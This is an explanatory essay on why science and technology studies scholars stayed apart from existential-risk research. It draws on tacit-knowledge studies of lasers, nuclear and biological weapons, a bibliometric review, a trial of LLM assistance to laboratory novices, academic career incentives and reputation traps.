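# Why Science and Technology Studies Scholars Stayed Outside Existential-Risk Research

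## The two fields and what each studies

Science and technology studies (STS) mostly uses ethnography, history and case studies to examine how people produce, come to trust and govern scientific knowledge and technologies. Existential-risk research examines threats that could end human life or permanently ruin its prospects, and most of the threats its researchers focus on come from technology. Both fields therefore study dangerous inventions and the people who build and regulate them, but they had little to do with each other for roughly two decades after existential-risk research took shape in 2002.

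### Science and technology studies

STS can stand for "science, technology and society" or "science and technology studies". In *The Floating Ampersand*, a memoir of building the field at Cornell and Harvard, Sheila Jasanoff (2016) traces the two names to separate beginnings on either side of the Atlantic.

In the United States, the field grew out of political concerns. By the late 1960s napalm, pesticides, reactor waste and the threat of nuclear war had made it hard to equate technical advance with progress, and universities set up programmes to teach students about the social consequences of science. Three scientists and a philosopher founded Cornell's in 1969. Its chief architect, the chemist Franklin Long, cared as much about disarmament as about teaching, and he also started a peace studies programme there. Social scientists took little interest at first. The founders hired Dorothy Nelkin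 to research problems they had no time for, and she mainly studied public disputes. Her 1979 collection *Controversy* has chapters on nuclear waste, air bags and vinyl chloride in the workplace. According to Jasanoff, people in case after case interpreted the same observations differently depending on their place in society, and the more powerful side usually got its interpretation accepted.

The European scholars started from science itself. David Edge, a former radio astronomer, set up the Science Studies Unit at Edinburgh in 1966. *Science and Technology Studies* (Martin, Nightingale and Yegros-Yegros, 2011), a study of the field's core literature, reports that sociologists had until then explained only why some science failed, because successful science seemed to need no explanation beyond its being true. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had weakened that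 view, and David Bloor, also at Edinburgh, replaced it in 1976 with his "strong programme". Under Bloor's rules, a sociologist of scientific knowledge looks for the social causes of a belief, stays impartial between beliefs that won and beliefs that lost, explains both in the same terms, and accepts that the rules apply to sociology too. The rules rest on the idea that the truth of a claim does not by itself explain why anyone came to believe it.

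A dispute over gravitational waves is one example. The sociologist Harry Collins, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), recalls that in 1972 he visited physicists who disagreed about whether Joseph Weber had detected such waves. Repeating the experiment could not settle the dispute, because physicists could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to find. They eventually settled it by agreeing that Weber had mishandled his data and statistics. Some scientists and philosophers later attacked work of this kind for making science look like an ordinary craft. Collins replies that he has always been enthusiastic about science and that an honest description of it needs a better defence than the word "rational".

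Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar used the approach to study a working laboratory and published *Laboratory Life* in 1979. In the 1980s others, including Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, applied it to technology and argued that no artefact has only one possible design or use. By the early 1990s American graduate programmes were adopting the name "science and technology studies", and the field now includes both traditions. *What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, lists questions including what makes scientific facts credible and how societies should measure risks and set safety standards.

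The field has had its own journal, *Social Studies of Science*, since 1971 and its own learned society since 1975. Stanford's STS program reports that over 1,500 people attend the society's annual meetings. The field also became more qualitative as it grew. In the 1960s and 1970s, its members used both case studies and counts of publications and citations. According to Martin and colleagues, the qualitative and quantitative researchers began to separate at the end of the 1970s, and the quantitative researchers eventually had their own journals and conferences.

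### Technology and social order

The central claim of STS is that technologies and social orders shape each other, a process Jasanoff calls co-production. In *Co-production*, she describes scientific ideas and technical artefacts as evolving together with the identities, institutions and ways of speaking that give them practical effect. Most STS scholars accordingly reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In Future Earth's interview *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, Jasanoff gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example of co-production, describing it as a new kind of body trying to bring a new kind of problem into the world. She says that experts who construct a picture of the world as it is also construct a picture of the world as they want it to be.

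STS scholars judge how dangerous a technology is by studying the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, institutions and rules that make it work, because the device alone doesn't show the danger. Existential-risk research dates from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which gives an example of such a system without using the term. Bostrom observes that people could technically use nuclear technology only for peaceful reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, states may find it very hard to keep the same technology out of weapons, an arms race can follow, and large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war.

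Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully pass on in writing. Collins's best-known case of it is the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and other laboratories set about copying it. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories and then of the five in North America that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on somebody from it. One group made what looked to them like an exact copy, could not get it to work and gave up.

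Collins later explained part of the trouble to Physics Today. A circuit diagram does not show that the lead from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode has to be short. A builder with only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, the obvious place for it, and the laser would not fire. Nobody knew how to write down this kind of knowledge, but scientists also withheld some knowledge deliberately. One of them complained to Collins of "pseudo publications" that looked complete but left something out, and scientists at rival laboratories answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more.

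The sociology of expectations studies how forecasts and promises attract money and people and so change what gets built. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, see this effect most strongly in technologies that have not reached the market, whose developers must keep investors paying before anyone has shown that the technology is useful. For example, two competing visions of pharmacogenomics, the matching of drugs to a patient's genes, circulated while the technology was still young, and each helped steer researchers' work.

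### Existential-risk research

In his March 2002 paper, Bostrom, then in Yale's philosophy department, sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss; a genocide is local and terminal; the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential, and he classes even a decade-long Nazi-style empire as endurable.

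The word "potential" makes the definition much broader than extinction. Bostrom calls sudden extinction a "bang", but he lists three other classes of existential risk. In one of them, the "crunch", human life continues but never develops into something posthuman. Critics inside the field later called the outlook behind this the "techno-utopian approach".

Bostrom treats existential risks separately from other risks mainly because nobody can learn about them by trial and error. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by suffering many of them, but an existential disaster happens only once. He adds that markets will tend to undersupply safety from extinction because it is a global public good, and that institutions formed by smaller disasters may fail against existential ones. Decisions about these risks also have to rest on subjective estimates. Before the first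 atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because decisions depend on what people can rule out at the time. STS scholars usually study cases that have documentary records or participants to interview, while existential-risk researchers have to reason about events that have not happened and would leave nobody to study them.

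Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković widened the subject in 2008 with an edited volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not it ends in extinction. This much broader category includes pandemics and regional nuclear wars with worldwide effects, which people have some experience of studying, along with supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts.

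By then the field had its first university centre. Bostrom established the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2005, within the Faculty of Philosophy and what is now the Oxford Martin School, and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute attributed the closure to "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett started the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, in 2011. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and its researchers have since run workshops on subjects from nuclear security to gene drives. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 by a group including Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, puts more effort into grants and public campaigning than into its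 own research.

Effective altruism and longtermism are both closely connected to existential-risk research. Effective altruism is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members try to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of resources; besides catastrophic risk, they support work on global poverty and animal welfare. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and in its strong form the overriding one. The Oxford institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and its staff included Toby Ord, who had founded the giving pledge Giving What We Can and wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a popular case for safeguarding humanity's future. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million to the institute.

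Existential-risk research is nonetheless separate from effective altruism and longtermism. Bostrom's paper is older than effective altruism, which took its name only around 2011, and the Oxford institute also drew money from the insurer Amlin, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. People can also want to prevent extinction without being longtermists, since extinction would kill everyone now alive. Bostrom treats future generations as a multiplier on that harm, and says the multiplier's size depends on whether and how much one discounts future benefits. Even with a multiplier of one, the harm is very large.

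### One technology, two sets of questions

Both fields study engineered pathogens. Bostrom put them fifth in a rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, and a badly programmed superintelligence. His evidence was a strain of mousepox that Australian researchers had accidentally produced while trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control. It killed 100 per cent of unvaccinated mice and 50 per cent of vaccinated ones. The researchers quickly published the work in the open literature.

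A researcher in Bostrom's tradition first asks whether a comparable human virus could kill everyone, or so many people that civilisation would never recover, and how likely that is. The researcher then asks who might release it, whether vaccines will keep pace, and which precaution would reduce the probability most. Bostrom worried particularly about publication. He found it hard to see how an open research programme could keep its findings from spreading, however dangerous they were.

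An STS scholar would more likely start with the laboratory, asking who can make the published method work and what they had to learn by working in someone else's lab. The scholar would also ask who decided that the experiment was acceptable and who had no say. A scholar who studies expectations would ask about the alarm itself as well, since it may bring in money for defensive research and so increase the number of people who know how to handle such viruses.

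The answers to each field's questions matter to the other. If making a virus is like making a TEA laser, publication gives readers less capability than Bostrom feared, and the danger comes more from trained people and well-equipped laboratories than from someone working alone from journals. Estimates of the risk should change accordingly. But the comparison may not hold, and Collins himself recorded reasons for doubt. Within a few years of the announcement, firms were selling the laser ready-made, and one later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The barrier seemed to be falling as the technique became routine, although the first laboratory he knew of that tried to follow that article began by telephoning its authors. A sociologist could find out whether virology has gone the same way through interviews and time in laboratories, and an existential-risk researcher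 needs to know this before estimating the threat. Sociologists need existential-risk research too, because a close study of one laboratory and its safety committee cannot by itself establish whether the worst outcome would be a local outbreak or human extinction.

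## What the absence consists of and how it can be measured

Showing that STS scholars stayed out of existential-risk research requires a record of who was in it. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) compiled one in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, which they call the first systematic bibliometric analysis of the field, meaning a statistical study of its publications and the works they cite. The review is largely the field's account of itself, since three of the nine authors work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Open Philanthropy funded the research.

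### Counting existential-risk research

In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, for every document with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in its title, abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, full text. The search found 3,437 documents, but many were unrelated to Bostrom's subject because people also use "existential risk" to describe a threat to one patient or one industry.

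Jehn and colleagues used bibliographic coupling to find the documents that belonged together. This method measures how far two documents cite the same works. Each shared reference adds one divided by the number of documents in the set that cite it, so rarely cited works strengthen the link more. If two papers share an obscure report that four documents cite and a famous book that 400 cite, the report adds 0.25 to the link and the book adds 0.0025. Two authors who both know the report probably follow the same debate, whereas people in many different debates cite the book.

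The team added up each document's links to the others and used a clustering program to group documents with similar references. They discarded documents that shared no references with the main network, documents whose links added up to less than two, and clusters of five documents or fewer. After reading titles and abstracts, they dropped eight clusters that most of the team did not consider relevant, and after a closer reading they dropped three more. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: the field's foundations, artificial intelligence, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, global resilience and food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

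None of the ten is STS. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the field could learn from system dynamics, ecology, international relations, public health, climate science and disaster risk reduction, a list that also omits STS. They conclude that the field is "still partially isolated from other research communities".

Existential-risk research is also a small field. It produced about ten documents in 2010 and over 150 in 2023, and in most years about a quarter of them concerned AI. Many of the most prolific authors work at a few organisations, including the Cambridge centre and, until it closed, the Future of Humanity Institute. About 75 per cent of authors are men, according to a program that guesses gender from first names. All ten of the most prolific authors are men. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60 per cent of the publications. STS began in the same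 two countries, so distance cannot explain why the fields had so little contact.

But an outsider would have had trouble finding the work. Unlike STS, existential-risk research has no journal of its own. The nearest candidates are *Futures*, a main outlet only for the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society*, a main outlet only for the clusters on AI and on reasoning. Many researchers also publish outside journals, on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, particularly on technical questions about advanced AI. Jehn and colleagues describe these posts as "essentially lost to everyone outside of these niche communities". Scholarly databases do not pick them up, so the count of 3,437 leaves out some of the field's own research.

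### What the review leaves open

Jehn and colleagues did not record any author's discipline. They grouped documents by the references they cite, so a sociologist of science who mostly cited climate research would end up in the climate cluster. Some of the work they describe is close to STS. The pandemics cluster includes Lynteris's history of the protective mask, from the Manchurian plague of 1910–1911 to its role as a symbol of modern medicine. The cluster on reasoning about risk includes an article by Aicardi and co-authors on how science fiction shapes people's ideas of the threat from AI. A reader could reasonably count either as STS, but neither would show that STS scholars had joined the field's debates.

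Roughly half of the original hits fell outside the main network. They include a 2021 critique of the field by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, even though Kemp is also an author of the review, and a critique by Schuster and Woods from the same year. Work by STS scholars who wrote about existential risk but cited their own field's literature could easily have fallen outside it too. But so would documents whose reference lists are missing or faulty in OpenAlex, so a document's position outside the network is weak evidence about its author.

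The choice of search terms probably matters more. Nuclear war has no cluster either, although researchers have studied it since 1945. Jehn and colleagues think this is because it was an established subject long before anyone spoke of existential risk. Research on asteroids and collapsing ecosystems is mostly missing too. The large cluster on climate change mainly contains work by existential-risk researchers on the climate, and much less by climate researchers on global catastrophe.

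This makes the absence of STS less peculiar. Several older communities that study disasters kept their own vocabulary after 2002, and some of the reasons may be the same for all of them. An explanation based only on something particular to STS, such as its politics or methods, would need evidence that STS scholars stayed further away than, for example, specialists in nuclear war did.

### A direct test

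Jehn and colleagues have put their data and code online, so a researcher could measure the absence of STS more directly. The researcher would fix a list of STS journals, including *Social Studies of Science* and *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, before looking at any results. They would then count how many of the 3,437 documents, and how many of the final 1,105, appeared in those journals. If STS articles made up a much smaller share of the 1,105 than of the 3,437, that would suggest that STS scholars sometimes used the terms without citing what existential-risk researchers cite.

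In the second step, the researcher would search everything the STS journals had published since 2002 for the two terms, then read the hits to remove loose uses. Most academic journals rarely mention human extinction, so the result would mean little without the same search in journals of sociology, political science and philosophy. An absence would need its own explanation only if the figure for STS were unusually low by comparison.

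Jehn and colleagues report neither count. Both counts would miss books and any articles that STS scholars published in other fields' journals. They also wouldn't show motives, since neither a scholar who thought existential-risk research was politically harmful nor one who had never heard of it would leave a trace in a database. Telling the two apart would require surveying or interviewing STS scholars, including those with no opinion on the matter. Jehn and colleagues did not do this. Published criticism is a poor substitute because it comes from people who cared enough to write it, and they may not resemble colleagues who were busy with something else.

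### Nuclear weapons

A search for the two risk terms can also miss STS research on catastrophic technologies that goes by other names. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, at Edinburgh, argued that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. People often say this is impossible because the physics will always be in the textbooks. Drawing on the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, the kind that Collins had found in laser laboratories. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, that knowledge would be lost, and anybody who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of it.

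*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarised the evidence for newspaper readers. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected to have trouble producing plutonium and enriched uranium, but little trouble turning them into a bomb. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

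Other countries then tried to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design the Americans were about to test. Stalin gave the project top priority and had some of Europe's best physicists working on it. It still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project had, and its bomb differed significantly from the one it was meant to copy.

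These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, and that alone would have caused delay. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and must have brought some of the skill home, yet Britain was still slow to copy the bomb. Perhaps the necessary knowledge was spread across too many people for a few to carry it, or perhaps money and materials mattered more than the argument implies.

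The better evidence comes from the designers. Those whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore were emphatic that their computer programs still needed human judgement, even though by the 1990s these ran to as many as a million lines and seemed to put much of the knowledge in writing. There were no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. Designers do have an interest in saying they are irreplaceable. The two sociologists also accepted a serious limit on their case. Nothing they found ruled out a crude bomb built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts, as South Africa had to some extent done.

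An existential-risk researcher would need to know how long states would take to rebuild their nuclear arsenals after disarming. If they could do it in a few weeks, disarmament would reduce the danger only until the next crisis, whereas a rebuilding time of years would let other governments notice and respond. STS-based research on this subject has continued. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, published in a journal of peace and disarmament, Ritchie (2023) draws on STS to treat a nuclear arsenal as a large sociotechnical system, and argues that lasting disarmament means undoing its materials, skills, meanings and institutions together.

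### Biological weapons

Kathleen Vogel took the same approach to biological weapons and addressed it to intelligence analysts. Her *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, compares two models of how biotechnology develops. Under the "biotech revolution" model, knowledge, materials and equipment spread around the world, techniques become routine, and people with little training can soon do what once took experts. Security specialists call this last step deskilling. The sociologist Paul Martin presented the "biotech evolution" model at a workshop Vogel helped to arrange in 2012. It comes from case studies that sometimes followed one technology for 20 or 30 years. The few innovations that succeeded typically took about 35 years to become useful.

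Vogel favours the second model. One of her examples is an experiment that alarmed officials in 2002, when American virologists announced that they had made a poliovirus from commercially available materials. Many people concluded that anyone could repeat it from the published article. She replies that the experiment worked only after the researchers had learned through practice to recognise what they were looking at, and that others had failed with the same materials and the written protocols.

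The figure of 35 years is less convincing as a guide to weapons because, as she notes, the case studies concern commercial biotechnology. Companies, unlike weapons programmes, have to satisfy regulators and find customers. Her complaint about the experts governments consult is easier to check. In 2006 American intelligence officials set up a group of outside advisers on biological threats, and she found no sign that it included historians or social scientists. Intelligence officials, like existential-risk researchers, were therefore worrying about dangerous technology without much help from STS.

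Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who trained in development economics and works on biodefence, reaches similar conclusions from the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that such intangible obstacles held back large programmes, small state programmes and terrorists, and that secrecy made the obstacles worse by restricting the spread of knowledge. In a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes Soviet facilities that received samples and extensive protocols for weapons designed elsewhere. Their staff could not produce the weapons until the original designers came to work beside them, and in one case adapting the process to the new site took another three years.

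She also thinks that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that a good enough assistant could put into words. Some of it belongs to individuals who do not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. An AI system's instructions are explicit knowledge, and a novice cannot tell when they are wrong. Even correct instructions for making an agent would cover only the first stage of a longer process. She reports that the American and Soviet programmes at times faced contamination they could not overcome and agents that failed at intermediate stages.

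A count of articles in STS journals would miss much of this research. According to the Wilson Center's profile *Kathleen M. Vogel*, the two women's 2010 joint article appeared in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists a second joint article, published in 2018 in *Politics and the Life Sciences*. However, it also lists an article that Vogel wrote with Michael Dennis for an STS journal, *Science, Technology, and Human Values*.

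She identified a gap in the argument herself in *Bioweapons proliferation*, where she wrote that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were not good enough to assess the threat or design policy. Saying that skill is a barrier does not establish how high it is or how fast new tools are lowering it.

### A trial with novices

An experiment in 2025 gave a quantitative answer to part of that question. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model how virologists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and some basics of using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet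 alone and 77 to also use the leading large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results of all five tasks, they later estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the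 models also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped. For these novices and these models, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

STS scholars can find some support for the tacit-knowledge argument in the trial. Nearly everyone failed at the core tasks despite having access to the public internet. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, as one would expect if people learn laboratory work by watching it. But other results count against a simple version of the argument. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because students usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3 per cent of the internet group and 68.8 per cent of the language-model group managed it without one. People can evidently pick up some tacit skills from videos and repeated attempts.

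In one of the core tasks, participants struggled partly because the language models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These errors were failures of explicit knowledge that had little to do with manual skill, and developers could remove them by building more accurate models. Hong and colleagues warn that their study did not measure the worst case and that newer specialised systems already make fewer such errors. The models they tested are now more than a year old. However, the novices had an advantage that a real group would lack, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and its contents and set the tasks separately. The novices also did not have to attempt the later stages of weapons development, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks most threat assessments neglect.

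Nine of the 153 novices, about 6 per cent, completed the core tasks. How worrying this is depends partly on the reader's question. A sociologist may see strong evidence that instructions are seldom enough, while someone estimating the chance that one person among many thousands could succeed will notice that 6 per cent is well above zero.

### Accidents

Sociologists also studied unintended disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some technologies, including nuclear power, are so complex and tightly connected that serious accidents will eventually happen however careful the operators are. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traced the loss of the space shuttle to NASA's engineers and managers, who over several years had gradually come to accept signs of damage as normal. Perrow and Vaughan both came from the sociology of organisations, and their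 books became standard reading in STS. They asked whether institutions can safely run a technology that must never fail, a question existential-risk researchers also have to answer.

STS scholars and their close colleagues were studying catastrophe before Bostrom named existential risk, and they continued afterwards. They wrote for sociologists, arms-control specialists and intelligence analysts about how people build, lose and mishandle dangerous technologies. They mostly did not ask whether such a technology could end human history, and they mostly did not use the label "existential risk" or take part in the institutes and forums of the people who were trying to answer that question.

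## Careers, journals and reputations that kept the fields apart

Scholars who change fields need a job in the new one and have to write in a form that its members read. They may also lose standing among their old colleagues. A young STS scholar without a permanent post would have faced all of these problems by moving into existential-risk research. Philosophers and computer scientists faced most of the same problems, but some of them moved anyway.

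### The job market in STS

Woodson, Harsh and Foley (2018) report in *Non-Academic Careers for STS Graduate Students* that STS programmes train students mainly for tenure-track posts, and that far more graduates want these posts than can get them. They organised a workshop before the STS society's 2017 meeting in Boston and another in Washington the following year. Graduate students there met people with doctorates in STS and related fields who worked in government, foundations and industry. Most of these panellists recalled STS faculty steering them towards academic careers, sometimes openly and sometimes through hints. One quotation from the workshops mentions the "stigma of not wanting an academic job".

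When posts are this scarce, students have good reason to choose topics that STS hiring committees will recognise. Leaving academia for a while is also risky. Woodson and colleagues report that STS students learn to write long analytical pieces, while most employers outside universities want short memos and often don't name the author. Someone who spent three years writing unsigned memos would have little to show a university afterwards. The risk would be smaller at an existential-risk institute, where staff publish under their own names, than in a government department.

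Woodson and colleagues give no count of STS jobs or applicants, and they wanted the programmes to change. Their panellists had all left the tenure track, so they were more likely than most graduates to have faced disapproval for leaving. But the worry about jobs is much older than their workshops. *Sociologists Of Science Cautiously Optimistic On Jobs*, by Durso, reports that Sal Restivo, a former president of the STS society, feared downsizing more than the "science wars" of the 1990s. In those disputes, many natural scientists treated STS as a dangerous attack on rationality. Scholars whose field already had that reputation may have been especially reluctant to study a subject that scientists associated with science fiction.

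It is harder to establish whether STS committees also insist on a monograph with a theoretical argument, or mark down candidates who have worked for the people they study. Woodson and colleagues examined neither point. A researcher could examine both by comparing the publications and past employers of candidates STS departments hired with those of candidates they rejected.

### Forums, preprints and short timelines

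Researchers who worry about existential risk from AI have their own employers, training programmes and places to publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes and criticises this system. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds many of the organisations in the system. The criticism is therefore unlikely to come from hostility to the field.

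Many of these researchers work for AI companies or for nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and those who expect human-level AI soon have little patience with academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in the rest of the world. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects such AI within two years might feel they had no time for "standing around writing".

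STS scholars work much more slowly. Even a doctoral project takes several years, so someone who expects advanced AI within two years would think a study begun today would come out too late. But that concern can't explain much of the separation before the 2020s. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years. Existential-risk researchers may have expected this sooner, but most probably thought there was enough time to finish a doctoral project.

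AI alignment researchers share much of their work on preprint servers and on two forums, LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Newcomers to the Alignment Forum have to win the trust of existing members, for instance by first posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment is not enough by itself. STS scholars could have done this, but they would have spent months writing in a form that earned them no credit in their own departments.

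In 2023 David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, reported three reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities tended to give for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues, according to Transformer. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it anyway. These are the impressions of one researcher who wanted his colleagues to publish more, and they concern machine learning rather than sociology. Still, people who would not write for the academic field closest to their own were even less likely to write for *Social Studies of Science*. Their trouble with the format also resembles that of the STS graduates who had to learn to write memos.

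Personal acquaintance also matters in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". An STS scholar who applied would usually have been unknown to the people hiring.

None of this stopped STS scholars from reading the work. The forums are free, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Publish or perish* disputed the idea that academics don't read blog posts, since many peer-reviewed machine learning papers come with one. The posts are also convenient for a sociologist of science, because researchers argue there in public and leave a dated record. Getting inside the organisations would be harder. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched the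 company's own papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. A company that careful has little reason to let an ethnographer observe it from the inside.

The parallel system also covers only part of existential-risk research. Most of the documents that Jehn and colleagues counted were not about AI, and an STS scholar could have found the university institutes at Oxford and Cambridge without joining a forum.

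### Reputation traps

The founders of the Cambridge centre knew from the start that their subject had a poor reputation. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls telling Martin Rees in 2012 that people thought some of the topics "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project mattered because that reputation might be keeping people from examining serious risks. The founders decided to use the standing of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to make the topics more respectable, so that researchers could find out which ones deserved attention.

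Price calls the problem a reputation trap. Once scientists regard a topic as disreputable, anybody who takes it seriously loses standing, so respectable scientists stay away. Outsiders then take the lack of respectable research as a sign that the topic deserves its reputation. People who have already lost standing cannot easily change this with evidence, because their colleagues discount it in advance.

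Price accepts that this usually does science little harm, because most fringe ideas are wrong and scientists eventually recover the few good ones. He thinks catastrophic risks are different because dismissing a real danger could be disastrous, while investigating one that turns out not to exist wastes some time and money. He takes the principle of weighing the two possible mistakes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors admit many patients who are not having heart attacks so as to miss few who are, while courts let some guilty people go so as to convict few who are innocent.

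Suppose an investigation costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £10 billion if the danger were real. Dividing the cost by the loss gives 1 in 10,000, and the investigation pays for itself on average if the chance of the danger being real is above that. A scientist might reasonably be almost certain that the danger does not exist and still want somebody to check.

The rule is hard to apply to extinction, however. The larger the supposed loss, the lower the probability needed, and for a large enough loss almost any warning would qualify. Researchers would then need another way to choose among the warnings, and reputation is one of the easy ways they have now. Price acknowledged this difficulty in 2015, writing that he was not sure how scientists could avoid the harmful traps without opening the floodgates.

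The Cambridge centre made this a research project. In 2015 it won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to study extreme technological risk, and one of the five subprojects was on "Extreme risk and the culture of science". In April 2017 the centre held a workshop at Trinity College with When Experts Disagree, a project at University College Dublin. The speakers included philosophers of science, Douglas among them, and people the organisers called mavericks. The mavericks described working on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. The organisers asked whether science could protect useful mavericks from its own "immune system".

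The project's subject was close to the centre of STS. Yet Price's account of the workshop mentions philosophers and mavericks but no sociologists of science. His list may be incomplete. If it is complete, the organisers either did not think of STS scholars or could not interest any of them.

Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had found nuclear fusion in palladium electrodes at around room temperature, and most of the groups that tried to repeat the result failed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price 2026) reports that within months scientists came to see the claim as disreputable as well as false. Price was affected himself when a physicist on the committee vetoed an editor's plan to include his essay on the subject in a collection of Australian science writing. He also quotes the chief scientist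 of a US Navy laboratory, who said others had considered the subject "a career ender". The laboratory's staff took it up because they thought a government laboratory had more freedom.

Cold fusion is good evidence that reputation keeps scientists away from a topic, but much weaker evidence that they lose anything by staying away. Price bet that two developers would show that their devices worked. In 2019 three physicists acting as judges ruled that neither developer had shown that its device was more likely than not to work, and a research programme funded by Google found no sign of the heat that Fleischmann and Pons had reported. Price replies that a topic can deserve investigation even if the probability that it is real is 5 per cent or less. He is right that the judges' ruling does not refute this. But a topic that has repeatedly failed to produce a reliable experiment is a poor example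 of a danger that scientists overlooked.

Some of the critics who put the chance that cold fusion is real below 5 per cent had links to Silicon Valley's rationalist community, whose best-known forum is LessWrong. Price offered to introduce them to researchers working nearby, but they showed no interest. They may have judged the evidence correctly, but evidently even members of a community that many academics considered odd were no more willing than other people to visit a laboratory with a bad reputation.

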